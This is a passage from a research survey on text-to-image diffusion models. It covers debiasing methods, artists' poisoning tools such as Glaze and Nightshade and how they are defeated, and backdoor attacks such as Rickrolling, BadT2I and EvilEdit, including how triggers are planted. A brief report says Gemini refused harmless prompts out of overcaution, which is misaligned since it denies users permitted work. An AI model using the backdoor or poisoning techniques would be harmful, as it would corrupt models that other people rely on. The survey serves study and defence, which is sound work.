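This loss falls as the two differences become closer in direction. Subtracting one average from the other removes what both sets of pictures have in common, such as all being portraits. Zhang and colleagues found that matching each prompt directly to its images often damaged the generated pictures, because the tokens encoded more than the intended attribute. They also penalized extended prompts whose similarity to the original fell below 0.8.

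The software uses each category's tokens equally often when generating images, or in any other proportion the user wants. It handles several attributes by adding their tokens. Each attribute needs only its own reference set, which is much easier to collect than one balanced set covering every combination. Training takes about five minutes per attribute on a single GPU.

The Fréchet inception distance, a measure of image quality that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better), fell from 67.4 to between 51.8 and 60.4, depending on the reference set. Without the similarity penalty, it rose to 77.8 with one of those sets. However, the comparison set consisted of varied photographs of faces, so a more varied set of generated faces can score better even if no single picture looks better.

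Zhang and colleagues used CLIP both to train the tokens and to label most attributes in the results, so their test may miss CLIP's own mistakes. They acknowledge that the tokens can pick up other features of the reference images, such as clothing style, and that the method is less reliable for subtle facial features.

### Guidance during sampling

Fair Diffusion changes the noise prediction at each sampling step. Besides the prompt, it takes descriptions of two groups, such as "female person" (e₁) and "male person" (e₂). In simplified form, it extends classifier-free guidance with a third term:

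$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\right] + d\,s_e\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,e_1)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,e_2)\right]$$

The number s_e sets the strength of the push, and d is either +1 or −1, chosen at random for each image. With +1 the image moves towards a woman and away from a man, and with −1 it does the reverse. Users can aim for an equal split by giving both values the same probability, or for another mix by making one more likely. The method requires no optimisation, but each step needs four noise predictions instead of two.

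A lookup table determines when to apply the extra term. If the prompt contains "firefighter", for example, the software finds the matching instructions. Anyone running the model can edit the table, but an occupation missing from it gets no correction.

Friedrich and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 150 occupations and counted a result as fair if between 46% and 54% of the people appeared to be women. The medians for the 86 occupations that leaned male and the 64 that leaned female both moved into the fair range. A median can hide large errors in individual occupations, and the researchers report that some still varied. "Dishwasher" was especially difficult because the model often drew the machine. In example pictures, a firefighter's gender changes while most of the composition stays the same. Instructions for non-binary people gave unreliable results.

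In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025) also change only the sampling, steering it away from regions of the latent space that correspond to a biased concept. They report less gender, ethnic and age bias for nurses, firefighters and CEOs, with negligible extra computation, but three occupations are a narrow test. They also found no statistically significant difference between bias ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o and by people, though that alone does not show that the two agree.

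### Fine-tuning towards a target mix

Bias appears only in the proportions across many pictures, so a single picture of a male lawyer is neither fair nor unfair. The usual training loss, however, scores one picture at a time. Training the model to make every picture look 50% female to a classifier would not solve this, because the easiest way to meet that target is to draw androgynous faces.

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, therefore calculate their loss on a whole batch. The inputs are a list of prompts, a classifier and a target distribution. The model generates N images from one prompt, and the classifier gives each image i a vector p_i of group probabilities. The method then draws N group labels u_1 to u_N at random from the target distribution and pairs them with the images so that the total change is as small as possible:

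$$\sigma^* = \arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert p_i-u_{\sigma(i)}\rVert$$

Here σ is a way of pairing images with labels. Repeating the draw and averaging gives the probability that each image should belong to each group. The most probable group becomes the image's target y_i, and its probability is the confidence c_i. The loss is

$$L_{\text{batch}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,c_i\ge C}\ln p_i(y_i)$$

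Here p_i(y_i) is the probability the classifier assigns to the image's target group, so the loss is large when that probability is low. The sum includes only images whose confidence reaches a threshold C, so uncertain cases don't affect the loss.

For two genders and an equal target, the pairing amounts to ranking the images from most to least female. Shen and colleagues used batches of 24 and a threshold of 0.8, so the top ten images get the target "female", the bottom ten get "male", and the middle four get no push. If a batch shows 4 women and 20 men, the women keep their gender, and the method pushes the 6 men with the least clearly male faces towards looking female. The other 14 men stay as they are, ten because their target is "male" and four because they fall in the uncertain middle.

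Two further loss terms limit damage to the images. One compares each image with the one the original model generates from the same starting noise, and penalizes differences most when the original image already belongs to the target group. The other keeps generated faces close to real ones.

To learn from this loss, the method has to pass gradients from the finished picture back through every sampling step. When Shen and colleagues first tried this on a simpler loss, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 rounds. The exact gradient multiplies effects across the steps, which makes it huge and erratic. They fixed this by treating the latent at each step as fixed and giving all steps equal weight. Fine-tuning still took about 48 hours on eight data-centre GPUs, compared with minutes for ITI-GEN, but the fine-tuned model needs no extra computation to generate images.

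In their main experiments, they adjusted the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 using 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. They defined bias as the difference between two groups' shares of the images, averaged over all pairs of groups. Its maximum is 1 for two genders, 0.5 for four racial groups and 0.25 for the eight combinations, so the columns below are not directly comparable. The last row shows the calculated score that a perfectly balanced model would get on average by chance with their samples of 60, 80 and 160 images per prompt.

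| Method | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Reminder in the prompt, for both | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Closed-form editing of attention weights, for both | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuning for both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Perfect balance, with chance variation | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

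A gender score of 0.67 means an average split of about 84 to 16, and a score of 0.16 means a split of 58 to 42. Fine-tuning for both attributes brought the scores close to the lowest the test could reliably detect. Fine-tuning for one attribute did not help with the other, so a developer who balances gender alone may still get almost no Black or Indian women.

The racial figures depend on how Shen and colleagues grouped people. Their classifier separated some categories poorly, so they combined White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one group. A model could therefore score perfectly on race without generating anyone who looks Middle Eastern or Latino.

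The effect was weaker on prompts unlike the training template. On 40 captions from the web, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", racial bias fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. The effect carried over better to pictures of two or three people. In one example, the prompt "a beautiful painting of woman" still produced women after fine-tuning, and more of them were Asian, without a similar increase in Black or Indian women.

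Similarity between images and prompts stayed at 0.39, but inspecting the images revealed problems that this score did not reflect. Some faces had an unnatural texture, some cartoons became noisier, and the model seemed worse at drawing Snoop Dogg. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the U-Net instead of the text encoder, the images scored higher for similarity to the originals, but skin texture got worse. The classifier also labeled some faces as one gender when they looked like the other to a person. The lead author inspected only a limited number of images, but these observations are a good reason not to rely on classifier scores alone.

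### Transformer models

These methods may not work on newer models. Shen and colleagues also tested debiasVL, an earlier method that removes biased directions from the text vectors. With the same prompt wording and training occupations, it reduced gender bias from 0.67 to 0.49 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but raised it from 0.67 to 0.98 in version 1.5. Since results can reverse between two versions of Stable Diffusion, they may also change in a transformer with different text encoders.

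*Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) applies a related idea to FLUX.1-dev without further training. It uses 14 stored vectors covering two genders, four racial groups and their eight combinations. FLUX has two text encoders, CLIP and T5, and the method changes only CLIP's output, partly to save computation. Associations that enter through T5 could therefore remain.

*FairFlow* (2026) compares its own debiasing method with others on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. On FLUX, its method had the best fairness scores for gender, race and the two combined. On Stable Diffusion 3, it scored best on race and on the overall average, but not in every category. The paper also measured image quality and how well images matched their prompts, and found a sharper trade-off between fairness and fidelity on Stable Diffusion 3 than on FLUX. These results are better evidence about debiasing transformer models than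 any from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. However, a method can rank first and still leave considerable bias.

### Gemini and specific prompts

In February 2024, Google launched image generation in its Gemini chatbot, using its Imagen 2 model. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported that users soon got historically false pictures, including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complained that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. Google paused the generation of images of people about three weeks after the launch.

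Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the company's mistakes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google's tuning was meant to make requests for football players, or for someone walking a dog, produce a range of people, but it failed to account for prompts that clearly should not show a range. Separately, he wrote, the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. He did not explain whether the tuning changed users' prompts, the image model or both, so the episode cannot be counted as a failure of any one method described above.

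His examples distinguish prompts that leave an attribute open from prompts that settle it. "Someone walking a dog" leaves ethnicity open, while "a white veterinarian with a dog" states it. A request for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't state an ethnicity, but the historical setting largely determines what an accurate picture looks like. This last kind is the hardest for software to recognise. A lookup table that matches only the word "soldier" would apply the same correction to a soldier from any period.

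The usual bias scores would not detect this mistake, because they rate any evenly mixed set of images as perfectly fair, even if the images show Vikings. A useful evaluation also needs prompts for which the method should leave the mix alone, and it should count how often the method changes it anyway. Shen and colleagues checked 19 general prompts written by users, but none tested whether a historical setting overrides the target mix. Wan and colleagues cite Gemini as evidence that current methods don't resolve bias effectively.

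In a staff memo reported by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable" and promised better evaluations and launch procedures. Gemini resumed generating images of people about six months later, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Google limited early access to paying users, starting in English, according to its *New in Gemini*.

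### Who chooses the target

When a prompt doesn't specify gender, someone still has to decide what mix of genders the model should produce. Critics can object that this is a value judgement, and that a developer who builds in an equal split imposes one view of fairness on every user. The methods above can't resolve this objection, because each takes the target mix as an input.

Friedrich and colleagues respond by giving users control. They aim for equal shares in their experiments but decline to argue for any particular proportion. A user could choose 70 to 30, match the occupational statistics of their own country, or temporarily over-represent a group in an advertisement to draw attention to discrimination. They acknowledge that the same control lets someone make stereotypes worse.

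The other common reply is that the target should depend on context. *FairGen* (2025), which presents another guidance method, leaves the definition of a fair distribution out of scope because it may vary with the use. Shen and colleagues likewise argue that equality is not always the right goal, and they tested a target of 75% young and 25% old people alongside equal shares by gender and race. On average, 24.8% of the people in the images were old, compared with 20.2% in the original model. When they balanced only gender and race, that share fell to 14.7%, even though age was not part of the target. They also applied the age target within each combination of gender and race. Otherwise the model could have met the overall targets while drawing white women only as young and Black men only as old.

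Both replies make the choice visible and easier to change, which is better than a mix that nobody chose. Developers still have to choose a default for users who never open the settings, and decide which groups to count. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their categories leave out non-binary people and people of mixed race, and that a classifier trained on faces may marginalise people with unusual features. Their method also doesn't help when a prompt such as "appetizing food" produces mostly Western dishes.

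## Poisoning by artists to protect their work

The methods for reducing bias require changing a model's prompts, sampling or weights, which artists whose pictures end up in its training set cannot do. They can only change their own pictures before publishing them. Several tools help them do this by altering a picture slightly, so that a model trained on it learns something false.

The tools have two aims. Glaze, AdvDM, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth add protective perturbations, small changes to a picture that should stop a model from copying an artist's style or a person's face. They defend against someone who downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it on 10 to 20 pictures by one artist, most of them protected. Nightshade tries to damage the base model for everyone who uses it. It targets developers who scrape the web for training data, and its few poisoned pictures have to outweigh many clean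 ones.

### A small visible change and a large change in features

For each picture, Glaze and Nightshade solve the same problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\left(F(x+\delta),\,F(g)\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(\delta)\le p$$

Here x is the artist's picture and δ is the change to its pixels. F is the encoder that turns a picture into the features the model learns from, which in Stable Diffusion form the latent. The guide picture g has the features that the altered picture should imitate. v estimates how visible the change is to a person, and p is the highest visibility the artist will accept. The software adjusts the pixels over hundreds of small steps, and these faint changes together move the picture's features toward those of g. The result still looks like x to a person, but a model that trains on it learns from features closer to those of g.

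Mist also attacks the encoder. AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth instead look for a small change to a picture that makes the noise-removing network's prediction error as large as possible, the reverse of what training does. *Adversarial Example Does Good*, by Chumeng Liang and colleagues, introduced AdvDM to protect paintings, while Thanh Van Le and colleagues designed Anti-DreamBooth to prevent fake pictures of real people. *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024), a survey, explains that a high error keeps the fine-tuned model from connecting the picture with the words that describe it. It also notes that protection against one way of using a picture can fail against another. For example, perturbations made for image-to-image models usually fail against Textual Inversion, which learns a new prompt token from a few pictures.

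### Glaze

*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) began with a survey of 1,156 artists, 97% of whom expected AI imitation to make some artists' jobs less secure. Over 95% posted their work online, and 53% of those had removed some of it or expected to post less. Many artists find customers through their online portfolios, so removing work can lose them business.

Glaze first picks a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own, such as that of a Van Gogh oil painting. It then uses Stable Diffusion to redraw each picture in that style with the same subject and composition, and the result becomes the guide g. Because g differs from the original mainly in style, the search uses its small allowance of visible change on style. Earlier tools for protecting faces shifted all of a picture's features at once, and in the Glaze researchers' tests they failed to prevent imitation even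 with highly visible changes. Glaze took about seven minutes per picture on an ordinary processor.

To test it, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the work of four living artists and 195 historical ones. They showed artists a sample of the imitations next to originals by the imitated artist and asked how well the protection had worked. The table gives the share who called the protection successful or very successful.

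| Test | Artists who rated the protection successful |
|---|---|
| No Glaze, living artists | 4.6% |
| Glaze, living artists | 94.3% |
| Glaze, historical artists | 93.3% |
| Imitator's model uses a different encoder | over 90.2% |
| Only a quarter of the artist's pictures are protected | 87.2% |
| Imitator adds noise or compression | over 87.4% |
| Imitator also tries to repair the lost quality | over 85.3% |

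Raters could judge the protection successful because the style was wrong or because the picture was bad, which is a sensible measure if imitators want pictures they can sell. But the researchers chose the fine-tuning procedure in all of these tests, and an artist cannot control which one an imitator uses. They also tried Scenario.gg, a commercial service that imitates a style from uploaded pictures by an undisclosed method, and raters judged the protection successful in 92.5% of ratings for living artists.

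Protection visibly changes the picture. At the strength used in these tests, over 92% of the surveyed artists were willing to post the altered picture instead of the original. Almost a third would still do so at four times that strength, when anyone can see the marks. Many of the artists already watermark their pictures or post them at low resolution.

### Why a few hundred pictures may be enough

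Nightshade has a harder task, because nobody can alter a large share of a training set with billions of pictures. Earlier attacks on image classifiers needed to poison 5% to 20% of the data. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nightshade* that poisoning a single concept depends much less on the size of the whole set than on the number of pictures of that concept.

In a hypothetical set of 500 million images, 5,000 are pictures of one concept. If 500 poisoned pictures are added, they make up 9.1% of that concept's data (500/5,500) but only about 0.0001% of the whole set.

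If the model merely reproduced these proportions, about one in eleven of its pictures would be wrong, but Nightshade aims to make nearly all of them wrong. Ordinary pictures of dogs and their captions vary a great deal, so their effects on the model's weights partly cancel out, while the poisoned pictures all push the weights in the same direction. To poison "dog" with "cat", Nightshade selects photographs whose captions are clearly about dogs. It uses an image model to generate typical cats as guides, then alters each dog photograph until its features resemble those of a cat. The caption still fits what a person sees, but the model learns to connect "dog" with the features of a cat. Ordinary prompts bring out the damage, whereas a backdoor needs a trigger.

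Real concepts are often more common than the one in the example. Shan and colleagues counted nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million pairs drawn from LAION-5B. Over 92% of the nouns appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions, but 0.04% is 240,000 pictures. "Dog" appeared in about 0.1%, or 600,000 pictures, so 500 poisoned pictures would make up less than a thousandth of them. The paper's claim that a concept typically has thousands of training pictures therefore fits rare words much better than common ones.

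### How Nightshade performed

The researchers first tried a cruder attack that paired pictures with the wrong captions, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. They attacked 121 objects and art styles, one at a time. In a small model that they trained from scratch on a million pictures, 500 mislabelled pictures of a concept led human raters to judge 82% of the results wrong, and 1,000 raised the figure to 98%. But a developer can catch this attack easily, because the captions don't match the pictures.

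Nightshade needed far fewer pictures. The researchers continued training SDXL on 100,000 new pairs plus poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned pictures for a concept, a CLIP classifier assigned 85% of the images generated for that concept to something else, and with 200 the figure rose to 96%. For clean models, it was below 8%. The damage also spread to related words, so replacing "dog" with "puppy" in a prompt would not avoid it. Among the concepts closest to the poisoned one, the failure rate was 76% with 100 poisoned pictures, while distant concepts stayed at about 5%.

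When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts at once, with 100 pictures each, SDXL got worse overall. Its Fréchet inception distance rose from 15.0 to 39.6, compared with 49.4 for a program that outputs random noise. This took 25,000 poisoned pictures, which is a fifth of the training data if they were added to the 100,000 clean pairs.

The results for single concepts also depend on the size of the update. If 0.1% of the 100,000 clean pairs mention dogs, the update contains about 100 clean dog pictures, so 100 poisoned ones would make up half of its dog pictures. Overwriting what SDXL had learned about dogs is still striking, because it had trained on many more pictures of them before the update. But the result is weaker evidence of what would happen if a developer mixed the same 100 poisoned pictures into a far larger collection.

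In the small model trained from scratch, an attack succeeded when the number of poisoned pictures reached about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept, which would be only 100 pictures in the invented example above. The existing models in the study had learned each concept from 986,000 related pictures on average. At the same ratio, an attack on a model trained on that much data would need about 20,000 poisoned pictures. Shan and colleagues did not test whether the ratio holds at that scale.

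When the person making the poison used a different model from the developer's, between 72% and 90% of the images the developer's model generated were still wrong. All four models tested were older than the flow-matching transformers now in use.

Common ways to clean a dataset also did little to stop the attack. Removing pictures whose captions matched them poorly caught 47% of the poisoned pictures but also discarded 10% of the clean ones. Writing new captions by machine, as the makers of Stable Diffusion 3 did for half their data, reduced the attack's success by less than six percentage points, because the captioning model still labelled a poisoned picture of a dog "dog", the word the attack relies on.

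### Simple processing weakens the protection

IMPRESS was the first published attempt to remove Glaze from pictures. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), Glaze's designers objected that its evaluation relied on automatic scores rather than human judgment, and that it worked poorly on living artists' art.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, designed a study to meet both objections. They protected the work of five historical and five living artists with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, then acted as a forger with access only to the protected pictures. They tried four countermeasures: adding random noise, a purification method called DiffPure, a variant of image upscaling they call noisy upscaling, and an improved version of IMPRESS. After fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures per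 artist, they generated an image for each of ten prompts. Five online workers compared each result with an image from a model trained on the unprotected originals.

Workers would choose the forger's image half the time if protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly. With noisy upscaling, they chose it more than 40% of the time for the median artist, for all three tools. The average was 43.5% for living artists and 42.2% for historical ones, so the objection about living artists does not apply to this method. The forger needs no access to the model's weights, and the software existed before the protection tools came out.

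Glaze also did worse than expected when the forger made no attempt to defeat it. Workers preferred 30% of the images made from protected art to those made from unprotected art, while Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze study implied at most 10%. They used a popular fine-tuning script instead of the Glaze team's, and they think this small difference probably explains the gap.

A forger can also try all four methods and keep the best image for each prompt. Hönig and colleagues report that, for every protection tool, the images chosen this way beat imitations made from unprotected art. The comparison favours the forger because it sets the best of four attempts against a single attempt from unprotected art, but a real forger could also make four attempts and keep the best.

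The study covered only ten artists, and protection varied greatly between them. The judges were not artists, because most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part in a study that exposed the tools' weaknesses. Professional artists might notice flaws that these judges missed. But lay people buy art too, so a forgery that convinces them can still take customers from an artist.

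Before publishing, Hönig and colleagues told the designers their findings, and the Glaze team released version 2.1 to resist the attack. The team wrote in its published reply that this version protects better than earlier ones and that the attack's effect varies considerably between styles and artists. Another group then trained a tool, *GLEAN* (2024), to remove version 2.1's perturbations and reported promising results.

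### A published picture cannot be updated

In these exchanges, an artist has to choose a protection before posting a picture, while a forger can wait for a better countermeasure. Once someone has downloaded the picture, the artist cannot strengthen the protection on that copy. Posting a new version helps only against people who don't have the old one, which web archives may keep available. Glaze 2.1 therefore did nothing for copies that people had already downloaded with version 1.1's protection.

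Hönig and colleagues conclude that better software cannot remove this disadvantage, because a perturbation would have to withstand every future training method. Their argument is strongest for style imitation, where a forger can keep twenty pictures and try again later with a newer method.

A developer who has already trained on pictures poisoned with Nightshade has a damaged model, and a countermeasure that appears later does not repair it. Shan and colleagues point out that the developer may have to go back to an earlier version. Further training on clean pictures helps only slowly: a Stable Diffusion 2 model that had learned from 500 poisoned pictures still failed 84% of the time after training on 200,000 more clean ones. However, the developer can clean the stored pictures before training the next model. Nightshade also cannot alter copies that a developer scraped before the artist used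 it, as its lead author, Shawn Shan, confirmed in The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023).

### Detecting and removing the poison

Hönig and colleagues did not test Nightshade, but *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) tested both Nightshade and Glaze against a program that detects protected pictures and removes the perturbation. Because anyone can download the protection tools, the researchers could make as many protected pictures as they needed to train a network to recognise the perturbation. The program detected 99.98% of the pictures protected with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones. A single trained network could recognise pictures from more than one protection tool.

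The filters in the original Nightshade study missed over half of the poisoned pictures. They looked for side effects of poisoning, such as a poor match between picture and caption, whereas LightShed looks for the perturbation itself. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses LightShed to study the patterns that Glaze and Nightshade leave, and describes how LightShed suppresses a picture's content and amplifies any structured change. LightShed could fail on a new tool that leaves a different pattern until someone retrains it.

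Shan and colleagues anticipated that developers might detect poisoned pictures. They argued that detection would still protect artists, since a developer who discards every poisoned picture isn't training on those artists' work. That argument fails if the developer can clean the pictures instead. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use tools like Nightshade still risk having their work used for training without consent. Her team shares LightShed's code only on request and only for research, which may slow others down but will not stop a competent group from building a similar tool.

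*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can defeat a range of protective perturbations. Attackers may therefore not need dedicated software, which earlier attackers had to find or train. The researchers expect the threat to grow as editing models improve, and they informed the designers of the affected tools. These models improve for commercial reasons unrelated to art protection.

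### What the designers claim

The tools' designers warned that the protection might not last. The original Glaze paper states that a future countermeasure might expose pictures protected today, and the researchers repeated this warning on their website and in emails to artists. They hoped to provide some protection until courts and legislators acted. According to Nightshade's website, as quoted by The American Genius, that tool is also unlikely to stay future-proof for long, but it can evolve to keep up with countermeasures.

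The Nightshade team's main argument for the tool is economic. Developers can ignore opt-out lists and instructions not to scrape a site, and artists have no reliable way to find out. In a statement quoted by DailyAI, the team said it aims to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data until paying for licences becomes a realistic alternative. Ben Zhao, who leads the project with Heather Zheng, said in the University of Chicago's *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy* that the tool should give copyright "a little bit of teeth".

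On this view, Nightshade still has some use as long as countermeasures cost developers something, but it is unclear whether the cost is high enough to matter. A developer would have to run a detector over billions of pictures and keep retraining it as the tools change. Developers already filter their data for quality and explicit content, though, so one more filter may add little to the cost. The economic argument is weaker for Glaze, because a forger has only about twenty pictures to clean and many forgers would not have bought a licence anyway.

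Hönig and colleagues argue instead that false confidence can leave artists worse off than no protection. An artist who trusts Glaze may post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The warnings reduce this danger but cannot remove it, because artists cannot check how vulnerable their own style is. Many may still judge weak protection better than none. Scientific American described an artist called Zakuga who runs every picture through Nightshade and then Glaze, as Zhao recommends.

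Artists also have few alternatives. In March 2025, ChatGPT users produced large numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. LightShed's project page cites legal analysts who thought the studio had few options, since copyright protects particular works, not styles. OpenAI then said it would block some requests for the styles of living artists. Developers can also try to remove a style from a trained model, but artists cannot force them to do either.

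### Effects on commercial models

In a 2023 test, Glaze disrupted Scenario.gg, a commercial service, but the result may not hold for current services or against someone who processes the pictures first.

The published evidence for Nightshade comes from models that the researchers trained or updated themselves, and the paper reports no effect on a commercial model. According to The Blaze's *Data poisoning tool allows artists to corrupt AI models*, Zhao answered worries about malicious use before the release by saying that it would be hard to do real damage to large models trained on billions of samples. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that a moderate number of attacks can disable a model, but the researchers tested that claim at a much smaller scale. They used the update with 100,000 clean pairs and the small model trained from scratch on a million, where similar damage took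 500 poisoned concepts.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether poisoning has affected a company's model, because companies rarely disclose their training data and a model can draw a dog badly for many reasons. Artists downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, and by 2025 the LightShed team put total downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at 8.8 million. Downloads don't measure how many poisoned pictures reached a training set and survived its filters, and that number is unknown.

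## Poisoning and backdoor attacks on image models

Artists who use Nightshade can alter only their own pictures, and they want to damage any model trained on those pictures. Other people who tamper with image models usually want a specific result, and many have more access. An attacker may control some of the picture-caption pairs in a training set, the whole training run, the text encoder, or a small add-on that other users download.

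Most attacks that researchers have studied plant a backdoor. The altered model works normally on ordinary prompts but produces something the attacker chose when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a single character. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared nine attacks in *BackdoorDM* and grouped them by effect. A trigger can replace the whole picture with a fixed one, paste a small image into a corner, add an object, swap one object for another, or change the style.

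The attacker's training loss is usually a weighted sum of two terms. The first measures how far the altered model's response to a triggered prompt is from the response the attacker wants. The second penalises differences from the original model on ordinary prompts, so a developer who tries out a downloaded model on such prompts may notice nothing wrong. Lin and colleagues show that several published attacks are special cases of this loss with different weights and targets.

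### Triggers in the starting noise

The first backdoor attacks on diffusion models, BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, appeared in 2023 and targeted models that take no prompt. Their trigger is a pattern added to the starting noise. The attacker changes the training data and the noising process used in training so that the model learns to produce one chosen image when the starting noise contains the trigger.

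Lin and colleagues re-tested BadDiffusion on a model that generates 32 × 32 pixel images. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the mean squared error between the output and the attacker's image was 0.02. When they switched to a faster sampler, the error rose to 0.36, the same level as after a defence had removed the backdoor. The attack also worked poorly on 256 × 256 pixel images of faces, with an error of 0.26 even when half of the training data was poisoned.

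Backdoor attacks that put the trigger in the initial noise are now mainly of historical interest. Stable Diffusion users normally supply only a prompt, and the program draws the noise itself, so an attacker would have to control the program as well as the model.

### The text encoder

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, moved the trigger into the prompt. They fine-tuned only the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The altered encoder turns a triggered prompt into nearly the same vectors as the attacker's hidden prompt, so the image network draws what the hidden prompt describes. They named the attack after an internet prank in which a link unexpectedly leads to a Rick Astley music video, and in one of their examples the model draws Astley instead of boats on a lake.

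"Rickrolling the Artist" planted backdoors in the text encoder of an image model. Many of the triggers were letters from other alphabets that look identical to Latin ones, so a user could not see the difference. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single GPU. An encoder with 32 backdoors still reliably made the model generate the attacker's pictures, and it scored only slightly lower on a standard image-classification test.

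A user is unlikely to type a foreign trigger letter by accident, so Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could insert it through a tool that improves people's prompts, or publish prompts containing it for others to copy. Software can scan prompts for foreign letters, but this would not catch a trigger that is an ordinary word. Even when the attack was triggered, the picture sometimes still showed part of what the original prompt described, and the researchers found it hard to change the appearance of celebrities.

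### The image network and small add-ons

BadT2I, which Shengfang Zhai and colleagues published in 2023, trains the image network, but not the encoder, to treat a caption containing the trigger like a different caption. EvilEdit, from 2024, writes the link between trigger and target directly into the weights of the cross-attention layers, without pictures or training. A third group of attacks misuses personalisation methods, which people use to teach a model a new object from a few pictures. These methods include DreamBooth, which changes the model's weights, and Textual Inversion.

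Lin and colleagues used each method to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw a cat instead of the requested dog when a prompt contained the trigger, and repeated the test on version 2.0. They used GPT-4o to assess whether a cat appeared and how much of the rest of the prompt the image still showed.

| Attack | Time to plant | Cat appears, version 1.5 | Rest of prompt kept, version 1.5 | Cat appears, version 2.0 |
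|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling (text encoder) | 5 minutes | 96.8% | 5.5% | 83.7% |
| BadT2I (image network) | 3.8 hours | 40.3% | 82.2% | 8.3% |
| EvilEdit (direct edit) | 17 seconds | 61.1% | 85.3% | 52.6% |
| Textual Inversion (new token) | 39 minutes | 88.7% | 30.3% | 67.7% |
| DreamBooth (personalised model) | 44 minutes | 51.3% | 60.2% | 4.4% |

No attack did well on both measures. Rickrolling kept almost nothing of the original prompt, but this version of the attack is designed to ignore it. BadT2I did much better when its target did not conflict with the prompt. It turned 91.3% of pictures black and white and pasted an image into the corner of 99.6%. The figure for Textual Inversion on version 2.0 may be a copying error, because Lin and colleagues report two identical scores for the corner attack on that version.

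All of these attackers control the training or edit the weights directly. BiBadDiff is closer to ordinary data poisoning, since the attacker only gives some training pictures the wrong captions. Its original test used captions that followed one simple template. With more varied captions, Lin and colleagues measured a success rate of 34.1%, and the model's ordinary pictures became much worse. This suggests that attacks are much harder for someone who controls only part of the data than for someone who controls the training run.

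### Newer architectures

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 both use a U-Net, so the table provides little evidence about current transformer models. EvilEdit and erasure methods that edit cross-attention layers would need to be redesigned for Stable Diffusion 3. Rickrolling should transfer more easily to any model with a CLIP encoder, although in FLUX it would leave the T5 encoder unchanged.

Researchers have begun to test newer models. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) evaluates a defence against BadT2I, EvilEdit, Rickrolling and two attacks from 2026. Its main experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which are both built on U-Nets, and it also checks the defence on the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3.5. As of September 2026, most of the evidence still came from U-Nets.

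### Unsafe pictures from harmless prompts

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) altered Stable Diffusion 2 so that an ordinary prompt, "a photo of a cat", produced a hateful meme. Their study, *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, was presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. A backdoor with an unusual trigger affects only people whose prompts contain it. With an ordinary prompt as the trigger, an attacker could choose one that members of a particular community are likely to type, so that they see the hateful image in normal use.

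For each of four memes, including an antisemitic caricature and Pepe the Frog, the researchers fine-tuned the model on between 5 and 50 variants captioned as photos of a cat. They measured the output's resemblance to the meme by comparing image vectors from BLIP. With 20 variants, the model reproduced the main features of all four memes. With five, the similarity was 77% for the caricature but only 53% for Pepe. Ordinary pictures of cats and trucks are about 60% similar by the same measure, so 53% does not show much resemblance.

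The damage spread to other prompts. A model trained to draw the caricature for "cat" also produced pictures resembling it for "dog", "airplane" and "truck". Wu and colleagues found that the damage was greatest for the concepts that the original model drew most like cats. Nightshade reported a similar spread to related words.

This spread helps an attacker who wants to damage a model, but it can expose one who wants to stay hidden. For example, the owner of a service might test "a photo of a dog" before launch and see the caricature. Poisoning with 20 pictures of the caricature also worsened general image quality, raising the Fréchet inception distance from 40.4 to 91.9.

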